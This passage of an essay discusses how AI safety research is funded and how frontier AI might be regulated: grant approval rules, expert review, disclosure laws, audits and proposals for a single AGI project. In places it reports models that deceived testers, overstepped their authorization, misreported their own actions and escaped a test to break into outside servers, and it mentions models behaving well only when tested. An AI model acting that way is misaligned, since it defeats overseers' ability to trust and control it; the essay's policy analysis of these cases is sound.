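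The number of approvals a project should need depends on how badly it could turn out, and this varies a good deal within AI safety. When an ordinary research project fails, the loss is mostly the money and time spent on it, perhaps $100,000 and a year, while a success might save the whole field several years, so a single approval should be enough. A project that would train a model to deceive its testers and publish the model, for example, should need more than one.

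Which rule is better also depends on how many of the applications are good. If only 40 out of 200 are, the same move adds 12.8 good projects and 51.2 bad ones, so requiring both approvals is better if a bad project loses more than a quarter of what a good one gains. A funder that receives mostly weak applications therefore has reason to require both approvals even when a failed project loses fairly little.

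Adding more funders strengthens both effects. If any one of ten independent reviewers can approve a project, nearly every good project gets funded, but so do 89 per cent of the bad ones. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning people can act alone, the person who most overrates the action is likely to take it.

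These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If two reviewers have the same blind spots, they approve and reject the same projects, and both rules produce the same result as a single reviewer, 80 per cent and 20 per cent. The 2022 post made this point about good projects that everybody misses, and it applies equally to harmful projects that nobody recognises as harmful.

The reviewers' skill can matter more than the approval rule. If there were equal numbers of good and bad projects, a single grantmaker who approved 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones would beat both two-reviewer arrangements, unless the loss from a bad project was less than about a quarter of the gain from a good one, or more than about four times that gain. The commenter's defence of small, well-informed groups is therefore sound, provided that such groups do judge that much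 better.

### Planned science and the jigsaw

Scientists argued about central direction of research long before AI safety research began. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and communist, argued that Britain spent far too little on science and wasted much of what it spent, because laboratories duplicated one another's work and scientists in one field didn't hear what those in another had found. He admired the Soviet Union for treating science as part of a national plan, and wanted scientists to help plan research to address hunger, disease and other human needs.

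Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who had turned to philosophy, spent much of the following decades opposing this idea. His best-known reply is *The Republic of Science* (1962), which asks how a group of helpers could finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. Dividing the pieces among helpers in separate rooms would be hopeless, since few of the pieces in any one room would fit together. Giving each helper a full copy of the puzzle would be little better than having one person do it. Polanyi's answer was that the helpers should work on a single puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever one of them fits a piece, the others can see which new pieces have become possible, and each looks for the one he or she is best placed to find. If a director told every helper which piece to try next, the group could work only as fast as the director could think.

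Polanyi's helpers, like Hayek's canner, adjust to what others have done without anyone's orders, but they respond to the puzzle itself rather than to a price. This makes the jigsaw a better model than the tin market for safety research, where most results have no price. But the helpers can coordinate this way only because they can see the pieces already placed and tell whether a new one fits. Frontier developers keep some of their safety work secret, for commercial reasons or because it would help attackers, so outside researchers cannot build on it. Researchers also cannot always tell right away whether a result holds up. A new method for making a model honest may seem to work for two years and then fail on a more capable model.

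Polanyi thought science needed an authority to hand out posts and money, and he wanted established scientific opinion to fill that role. He argued that no scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlaps form a chain that keeps standards roughly equal from astronomy to medicine. The chain is weaker in AI safety because the field is young and its members, who include mathematicians, lawyers and former hedge-fund managers, often don't accept one another's standards.

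Bernal was right that researchers who choose their own problems may all crowd into the easy ones, a risk the jigsaw analogy obscures. In AI safety, dull or unprestigious work may go undone even though everyone agrees that somebody should do it. A funder can address this without telling anyone how to do the work. In September 2026 Coefficient published a list of organizations it would like to exist and invited founders to come forward, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million depending on the stage. Founders still propose how to fill these gaps, although Coefficient chooses which founders to fund.

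### Freer grants and a wartime office

Economists have tested one part of Polanyi's case, the claim that scientists do better work when their funder leaves them alone. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of paying American life scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, typically pays for a project the scientist has described in advance, for three to five years, and is strict about renewing the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, picks people instead of projects. It supports them for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is patient if the first few years go badly.

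The institute chooses scientists who are already exceptional, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the benefit of its funding. The economists therefore compared 73 of its scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of the institute's choices. They estimated that the freer funding raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and the output of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. It also led to more failures, with the institute's scientists publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before their appointment.

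One would expect people who explore to have more hits and more flops. But the study can't entirely rule out that the institute spotted promise that didn't show in the records, and the institute also gave its scientists more money. The study also isn't evidence for having many funders, because the institute is a single organization with a central selection committee. Its success suggests that a central funder does well to choose people carefully and then let them choose the experiments, since their tacit knowledge counts most there.

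The largest example of centrally directed research that worked is probably American science in the Second World War. President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development in 1941 and put the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat report in *America, Jump-Started* (2023) that the office spent $536 million (around $9 billion today) on more than 2,200 contracts with over 450 companies and universities. It helped produce better radar, new treatments for malaria, and the proximity fuze, which explodes a shell near its target.

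Bush's office chose the problems, with advice from the armed forces, but the contractors mostly worked out how to solve them. This helped when the office backed the wrong method. It paid for a large effort to make penicillin by chemical synthesis, while the Department of Agriculture and the drug companies worked on better ways of growing the mould. Synthesis did not produce usable amounts during the war, and the troops' penicillin came from mould. If the office had been able to put everyone in the country on synthesis, its mistake would have done much more harm.

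Supporters of a large central programme for AI safety can fairly cite Bush's wartime record, but he had two advantages that they would lack. The country agreed on the aim of winning the war, and he learned quickly whether the research worked, because crews soon reported whether a radar set could find submarines. No one can yet test a safety method on the models of 2030. Bush's record is also a single case, and we cannot compare it with how the same war would have gone if America had left its laboratories to direct themselves.

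### How well experts judge proposals

Whatever the arrangement, somebody has to tell good proposals from bad ones, and the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example were only assumptions. Medical research offers some real numbers. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) looked at more than 130,000 grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse went with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents later, so the scores had some predictive value. But when Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications, all of which had eventually won funding, the scores for any one application were no more alike than scores for different applications. Reviewers seem able to see large differences in quality but to be guessing about small ones.

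AI safety has no record of outcomes to check against, so researchers have measured agreement instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge safety proposals, and also learned a good deal about how people judge them. They had a model write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

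Before the discussions, researchers chose the same proposal as colleagues who had seen the same pair only 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give about 50 per cent. Discussion did not generally increase agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose to 68 per cent only when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons.

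For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs that one other researcher had scored in full, the figure was 83 per cent. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60 per cent of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

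People quote the 77 per cent figure, but the 53 per cent figure is closer to what a funder faces, because a funder can't discard the difficult pairs. It may be slightly too low for real applications, since a single model wrote all the proposals and they were probably more alike than the mixture of good, bad and eccentric ideas that a foundation receives. But agreement is easier to achieve than accuracy, and ten researchers from the same few programmes could all favour an idea that turns out to be useless.

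These results weaken the case for a committee that ranks the whole field's proposals and funds them in that order, since another committee might rank them differently. They don't show that a lone regranter would judge better. If reviewers approve half of the good projects and half of the bad ones, requiring two approvals funds 25 per cent of each group and accepting either approval funds 75 per cent, so the rule only changes how much money is spent. In that case it makes more sense to give small grants to a variety of projects, and larger ones later to those that produce results, than to spend another month comparing applications.

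### Shared screening, separate money

If experts can recognize clear cases but not close ones, a natural approach is for a central body to stop the clearly dangerous projects and leave the rest to many funders. A commenter on the 2022 post proposed nearly the same arrangement, in which a central team would remove the obviously bad projects and donors would choose freely among the others.

The figures from Sah and Stiglitz's model show why this is attractive. Suppose a screening team stops 90 per cent of harmful projects and 5 per cent of good ones. The remaining projects go to two independent funders, either of whom can approve them. About 91 per cent of good projects (0.95 × 96 per cent) and 4 per cent of harmful ones (0.1 × 36 per cent) then get funded. Requiring both funders to agree, without screening, would let through about the same share of harmful projects but only 64 per cent of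 good ones. This arrangement works because the screening team judges only whether a project could do serious damage, while the funders also judge whether it is a good idea. If the team also removes projects it finds unpromising, good projects whose value it fails to see will never reach any funder.

Many funding schemes have several donors but only one set of judges, so the extra donors don't bring in more local knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a £27 million fund for alignment research with money from OpenAI, Microsoft and others. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and announced a first 60 grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes a fund to which 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million in 2025, with Longview's grantmakers choosing the grants. Pooling donations in this way spreads the cost and may protect a fund from losing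 its only donor.

SFF works the other way round, with two main donors and many judges. About 40 people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and a grant from any of them guarantees the applicant a place in the next main round. Twelve part-time recommenders then advise the donors on that round. In 2026 SFF also asked nine outside organizations for nonbinding opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. The fund's chief executive admitted that that year's process had caused confusion and delays, and that some projects its evaluators recommended had not gone forward. SFF had expected to hand out between $2 million and $4 million through one of the three tracks, but Manifund records that the track ended up with $31 million.

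Lightcone Commons, which opened to applications in the summer of 2026, lets any number of donors use the same evaluators while keeping control of their own money. Donors can read the applications and almost all of the evaluations before they commit anything. Its designers worried that each donor would rather wait for somebody else to pay, a problem peculiar to charity, so they divide the cost of a project among the donors who want it, in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $8 million and another $2 million, and both want to fund a $500,000 project, the first pays $400,000 and the second $100,000. The platform also records the evaluators' recommendations so that donors can learn whose judgment to trust. That would be valuable in a field with so little feedback, but it will take years, and donors will still have to decide what counts as a success.

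There is little evidence yet on how often freewheeling regranting does harm. The best-known programme belonged to the FTX Future Fund, which closed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in a fraud. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, thinks the field may be returning to that style. Four years after the fund closed, Young still had to ask readers to name the most harmful grants of that period. A list of them would help settle how strict screening needs to be.

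A screen also stops only the funders who choose to respect it. One commenter in 2022 doubted that refusing money would stop many risky projects, because AI is fashionable and a determined applicant can usually find another wealthy funder. The commenter suggested that grantmakers tell such applicants plainly that they think the project is dangerous, and put them in touch with a specialist who could talk them out of it or help them make it safer. This would cost only a salary or two and require no power over other funders, and the applicant would learn more than from a bare rejection.

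## What a regulator would have to know

A government can fine an AI developer, inspect its offices, or forbid it to release a model. To use these powers well, it needs facts, most of which the developers have and some of which nobody has yet.

### Rules that expect to be wrong

American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before they adopt it. *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, a law blog post by Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee (2026), describes this procedure as partly an answer to Hayek, because it collects dispersed knowledge. A trucking firm can tell the agency that a proposed brake freezes in a Montana winter. But no commenter can report how firms will behave once the rule is in force, or what someone will invent the year after. Those facts don't exist yet, so a longer consultation won't find them.

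Suppose a regulator drafts a test of whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them. Engineers can comment on what the test would cost and which kinds of deception it misses, but they cannot say whether next year's models will recognize the test and behave well only while taking it.

Kiesling and Lee think humility should change how an agency writes a rule, not whether it writes one. For example, a sunset clause ends the rule on a fixed date unless the government renews it. A pilot applies the rule to a few firms before it binds the rest, and a later review compares the rule's results with what was promised. Under a costly opt-out, a firm can pay to escape the rule, and its choice gives the agency a rough idea of what compliance costs that firm.

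An example shows what a sunset clause can be worth. Suppose there is an even chance that a compulsory safety test works and brings a net benefit of $100 million a year, and an even chance that it catches nothing and wastes $60 million a year. Over ten years, a permanent rule has an expected value of

½ × 10 × 100 − ½ × 10 × 60 = $200 million.

If the rule lapses after two years and the government renews it only if it works, the value is

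½ × 10 × 100 − ½ × 2 × 60 = $440 million.

The clause adds $240 million by stopping the waste early, but it also gives opponents a chance to end a good rule. If they succeed with probability *q*, the clause loses ½ × 8 × 100 × *q*, or 400*q*, million dollars, so it is worthwhile if *q* is below 0.6.

All this assumes that two years are long enough to tell whether the test works. That is reasonable for a test that stops chatbots from giving patients the wrong dose, since hospitals would soon notice the difference. But suppose the test is meant to prevent a disaster that has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Even if the test were useless, there would be a 96 per cent chance of two years without a disaster, so two such years would give the government almost no evidence that the test works. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends revisable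 rules as the default for new technologies, but separate treatment for very unlikely and very damaging outcomes. It recommends that regulators name these outcomes and work through them as scenarios before any of them happens. This is better than waiting, though a regulator that has imagined the wrong disaster may not find out for years.

### General rules and specific commands

A regulator can also rely less on its own foresight by writing general rules instead of commands. Hayek set out the difference in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). A command tells a particular person what to do, so whoever issues it has to know that person's circumstances. A general rule applies to people and situations the lawmaker has never heard of, and those people use their own knowledge to decide how to act within it. Hayek added that the two shade into each other as instructions become more detailed. For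 a frontier developer, the range might run:

- Pay for the harm your models do.
- Take reasonable care before you release a model.
- Publish the safety tests you have chosen, and report serious accidents.
- Run these six tests, and release nothing that fails one.
- Do not release this model until you have retrained it.

A court enforcing the first instruction has to know what harm occurred and who caused it. A regulator can't sensibly give the last instruction without knowing nearly as much about the model as the developer's safety staff.

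General rules can be severe. A ban on all models above a certain size would stop far more than an order about one model. Hayek accepted some rules of this sort. He mentioned a ban on phosphorus matches, which poisoned the people who made them, and thought that no principle could settle whether such a law was justified. The government had to weigh its disadvantages against its benefits. He warned that people usually underestimate the disadvantages, because nobody can fully count the new developments that a law prevents.

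### Doing without AI statutes

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that legislatures should usually write no laws specifically about AI. The law of negligence, fraud, contracts and defective products already covers most of what can go wrong, and judges extend its principles to new facts one dispute at a time. Lawmakers cannot know how much risk different people will accept, or which useful products a statute would prevent. They turn to the large companies for expertise, and the companies suggest rules that suit themselves. Statutes are also hard to repeal, so a bad guess stays in force.

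Dickinson draws a comparison with alcohol, which scientists have studied for at least a century while still disagreeing about whether moderate drinking does harm. He asks what hope there is, then, of writing wise laws about generative AI today.

Under existing law, a lawsuit over an AI system may also succeed even if nobody can point to the part that failed. Dickinson cites the cases against Toyota over cars that accelerated by themselves, which a federal court let go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the software fault with certainty. He also describes a proposal by another law professor, Mihailis Diamantis, to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of everyone, human or machine, who does the same task. A court could apply that standard without understanding how the system works.

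A trial is a good way to gather dispersed knowledge. The patient, the nurse and the engineer can all testify, and lawyers can demand the developer's emails. But somebody has to be hurt first. If a model deceives its testers and harms no one, nobody has a reason to sue, and the records stay closed. Near misses of this kind are often the most useful evidence about safety, and the courts Dickinson relies on would rarely see them. (Liability also runs out when a harm exceeds what the developer can pay.)

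The objection from ignorance is also stronger against some laws than others. Dickinson's examples are mainly laws on faked images, manipulative websites, discriminatory algorithms and personal data. He asks whether having fewer deceptive political fakes is worth the loss of some good parody, and answers that no one knows. That is a fair criticism of bans. But a legislature doesn't need to settle such trade-offs before making developers report accidents, because the purpose of reporting is to collect facts. It still has to define an accident, and a bad definition will waste people's time, but this is a smaller mistake than banning a useful product.

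Dickinson cites Hayek's *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973) in favour of general, abstract rules. In the same book, Hayek wrote that legislation has to correct judge-made law when it develops in a bad direction or when judges are too slow in adapting it to wholly new circumstances. Dickinson also accepts legal change that is "rare, modest, and general". He persuasively warns against statutes that prescribe how developers build AI, but his argument leaves room for laws that let regulators find out what has been built.

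### What insiders knew in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two internal evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorized to do, and the other how it reported its own actions. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so the company presumably gave up something by cancelling it.

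OpenAI had the model, the tests and the people who could interpret them, while an outside regulator would have had to ask for all three. This is the best recent example for people who want to leave such decisions to developers. But it is only one example, and we hear mostly about decisions that companies choose to announce. If another developer found a similar fault and released its model anyway, the public might never know. OpenAI also chose the tests and the pass mark, and could change either.

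Governments do have some access to models before deployment. In a written answer of 3 December, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), the minister Chris Elmore told an MP that Britain's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before they are deployed. He attributed this access to the institute's strong relationships with developers and mentioned no legal power to demand a model.

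METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider can learn much that the public may not get to see. Anthropic gave METR internal data so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

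Access also affected METR's judgment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the published risk report would have had Anthropic's opinion and no good way to question it.

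Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text, and the company refused. Its head for the UK and Ireland accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White 2026) that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne replied the same day under the same title (Byrne 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for not publishing something is not a reason for keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and he is right about the reason Anthropic gave, which concerned rival developers. But each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and few MPs could interpret the evidence without expert help, so an agency with technical staff and secure computers would be a better recipient.

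In the third case, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

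*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and reports its account that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

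Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says she was told that she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. Balesni believes all three were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In their joint letter, they deny leaking concerns about monitoring to the press and say they fear OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

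Outsiders cannot tell from the published facts which account is right. Either way, an OpenAI engineer now has reason to be careful about what to say when an auditor calls. Much of what an auditor needs comes up in conversation, when someone mentions that a test result looked odd or that a colleague ran the test differently. A government can demand documents, but it will learn little of this if employees are afraid to talk.

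### Leaving it to developers or making them tell

In September, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed to ask whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require such tests (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

The 2026 cases favour compulsory disclosure more than they favour leaving everything to developers. Somebody already knew most of the facts at issue and had written many of them down. The people who had these facts also had reasons to withhold them, and a legal duty to disclose can change that. Tacit and undiscovered knowledge, the hardest obstacles for a planner, played little part. The cases do not show that a government should have decided whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. An agency could have received the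 test results and left the decision to OpenAI.

Developers could meet such a duty without publishing the information. Bank supervisors read confidential records that a bank's competitors never see, and an AI agency could work the same way. Developers would still have the same reasons to misreport as Myerson's seller. Epstein also observes in *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge* that regulators often favour whichever company makes the best presentation.

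American aviation has had a partial remedy since 1976, when pilots became able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. Thousands of pilots and crew members file reports every month. AI developers are far fewer and have more to lose from each report, so the same promise might persuade a smaller share of them, but it would remove one reason to stay silent.

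### A ban, a report and an audit

The most centralized proposal now before the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far surpasses people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected to the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

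A government that bans a type of AI system does not have to judge every safety method. It has to make one large judgment, that nobody can yet build such a system safely, and then it has to recognize the system. The second task brings back the knowledge problem. If the law lists traits, somebody has to test each model for them, and the people who know how to do that mostly work for developers. If the law instead limits something easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training, inspectors can enforce it, but the limit will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A ban also prevents anyone from learning what the forbidden systems would have been like. Its supporters would reply that they do not want anyone to run that experiment.

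State laws require less. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main source of new knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protected reports by employees |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
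| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |

Under these laws, the developer largely chooses its own precautions and describes them in a framework. The state learns what the developer promised and, if the reports are honest, when something went wrong.

California's law would have helped only partly in the three cases of 2026. When a model deceives its developer to escape control, the law counts this as a serious incident if it greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. GPT-6.1 Astra's results would probably have fallen under that exception. The exception is sensible, because a developer that had to report every bad result would have a reason to run gentler tests, but it means the state may learn nothing from a model that its developer shelves.

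The law also lets developers black out trade secrets in the documents they publish, though they must explain the omissions and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic could therefore have withheld the same kind of evidence from the public under California law, but a later investigator could have asked for it. The law protects employees who warn the authorities, or people in the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't obviously protect an engineer's daily conversations with an outside auditor, so a separate right to speak to auditors would be useful.

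An audit goes further than a report, since the auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised. Judging whether the promises were good ones is much harder. An accountant can confirm that a company ran all twelve of its tests, but only someone with red-teaming experience will notice that the tests miss the obvious attack. Few people have that experience, and developers pay them well.

An agency does have one advantage over engineers at any single company, because it can compare reports from every company. Epstein, who admires Hayek's defence of prices, thinks Hayek made too much of intuition and local knowledge. Baseball clubs once relied on scouts watching players, and now they also calculate what each player is worth. Similarly, an agency with two hundred incident reports might notice that models usually escape from tests through the same kind of network connection, even though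 each developer had seen it happen only twice and thought it was bad luck.

California also has a way to correct its law. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that will miss a growing number of capable models as developers learn to build them with less computing. The legislature told a state department to recommend changes to such definitions every year. Kiesling and Lee want this sort of review, although somebody still has to act on the recommendations.

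### Paying rivals to regulate

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a way to bring discovery by competition into regulation. A government would set the result it wants and license private companies as regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules, but could choose which one. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

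Suppose the target is at most one dangerous error per million answers to medical questions. One regulator inspects how developers train their models, another monitors live conversations, and a third pays nurses to look for mistakes. The government does not need to know in advance which method is best or cheapest, because it measures only the errors. Lange's planning board was supposed to work similarly, monitoring the stocks in warehouses and leaving the factories to their managers.

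This works only if the government can see the result. Imagine a strict regulator that catches 90 out of every 100 serious faults and charges $20 million a year, and a lax one that catches 50 and charges $5 million. If faults come to light within months, the lax regulator's clients will have five times as many failures, and the government can act. If the faults cause only one disaster a decade, both regulators will have perfect records for years, and developers will save $15 million a year by hiring the lax one.

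Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage bonds paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to bonds that later collapsed. The temptation to be lenient could be worse in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a private regulator might depend on one client for a third of its income. Regulatory markets look promising for frequent, measurable harms, but for rare disasters the government would have to judge the private regulators' methods, which would take most of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

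### One authority or many

AI companies sell across borders, so a single international regulator has clear advantages. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at how such bodies did in trade, the environment and other fields. A central body saves its members from duplicating work and from sending delegates to dozens of meetings, which poorer countries and charities struggle to afford. It can also stop separate treaties from working against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protected the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties took almost thirty years to amend the treaty.

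However, central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution would be brittle, because it gives lobbyists a single target and may block better efforts if it fails to adapt. But they note that powerful companies and countries can also dominate a scattered system, since they can afford to send people to every forum.

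They conclude that a well-designed central body would be beneficial but a badly designed one could be worse than none, and that governments should watch whether the existing patchwork fills its own gaps. They suggest sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation to keep a central body flexible. This is sensible but settles less than it seems to, because whoever designs the body has to know what a good design is, and nobody has much experience with that in AI. Their historical examples also come mostly from trade and pollution, where governments knew far more about what companies were doing than they know about frontier AI.

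Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, prefer many authorities. They argue that generative AI grew out of decentralized experiment and evolving norms, and they want to continue that process through private governance and soft law (standards and codes that no court enforces) within a federal system. They do not assume that whatever emerges will be good, since generative AI can also help conspiracy networks and violent militias organize without a planner. Soft law is easy to revise when people learn something new, but it relies on developers wanting to comply. A group that intends to spread propaganda will ignore a voluntary code, and a developer under pressure from a rival may reinterpret one.

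Federalism can produce a different kind of knowledge, because states can try different laws and compare the results. Kiesling and Lee give the example of charging stations for electric cars. California splits the job between utilities and private firms. Florida let utilities build networks but reversed that policy in 2024, and Texas generally keeps utilities out. Anyone can compare how well drivers are served in each state.

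AI laws make a poorer experiment because people in all fifty states use the same few models, whereas a charging station operates in only one state. A developer that faces three disclosure laws will probably write one framework to satisfy the strictest, and if its models become safer, nobody will be able to tell which law was responsible. Complying with fifty different laws would also take time that developers could spend on safety. Dickinson cites a count of 1,000 AI bills in Congress and state legislatures in the first four months of 2025.

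States can still learn from each other about the laws themselves. By 2029, regulators in Illinois should know whether their auditors found faults that developers had left out of their reports to California. Regulators in New York should know whether a report written within 72 hours is useful, or engineers need the full fifteen days to work out what happened.

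## One AI project or one controlling AI system

Even a strict regulator leaves several companies to build AI in their own ways. A single development project would end that, and a single AI system in charge of the world's affairs would leave people with little to decide. Proposals for either usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought, a research group that studies how societies should prepare for AGI, defines it in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

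### Owning the developers and merging them

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how common the comparison has become since then. But the government has spread its own money more widely. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a set of 278 projects that use AI for science.

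Other proposals borrow the name of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund, but their plans differ widely. For instance, Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, wants scientists to organize their response to AI, which need not affect who builds it.

Most of this year's American proposals are about ownership. Senator Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that President Trump is open to partial ownership. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested 5 per cent. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for full government ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize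 Them* (2026) would turn those two companies into national laboratories, but only if investors give up on them.

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes all of this on Hayek's grounds. It argues that markets are a discovery process, which public ownership in any form would replace with political decisions. This is a fair objection to a merger but a much weaker one to a 5 per cent stake, which would leave the companies as rivals with their own research plans, though a government with shares in all of them might still prefer that they compete less. Even full public ownership need not mean a single project. The US government owns both of its main laboratories for designing nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, and it founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a rival. The knowledge argument is about how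 many groups can try something different, whoever owns them.

### What a merger would gain and lose

The most careful comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It begins with racing, in which developers neglect safety for fear that a competitor will overtake them. A single Western project would have no Western competitor. Forethought thinks this gain is smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation can slow several companies down. Rivalry also gives companies some reason to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can recognize them. Recognizing them is hard, though. A hospital can notice that a model gets doses wrong, but it can't tell whether the model would deceive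 its testers.

A merger would also remove a reason for secrecy. Anthropic withheld METR's most informative evidence because it might help other developers, and after a merger there would be no other Western developers. If one team learned that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, it could warn everyone the same day.

It might not do so, however, because the leaders of a project who fear spies tell their own staff very little. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example from the original Manhattan Project in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge were storing the material in ways that could have set off a deadly nuclear reaction. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold that much. The physicists at Los Alamos knew that far less is dangerous when it is dissolved in water, but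 secrecy rules had kept this from the people handling the tanks. The danger was discovered only because a physicist visited and saw how the uranium was stored.

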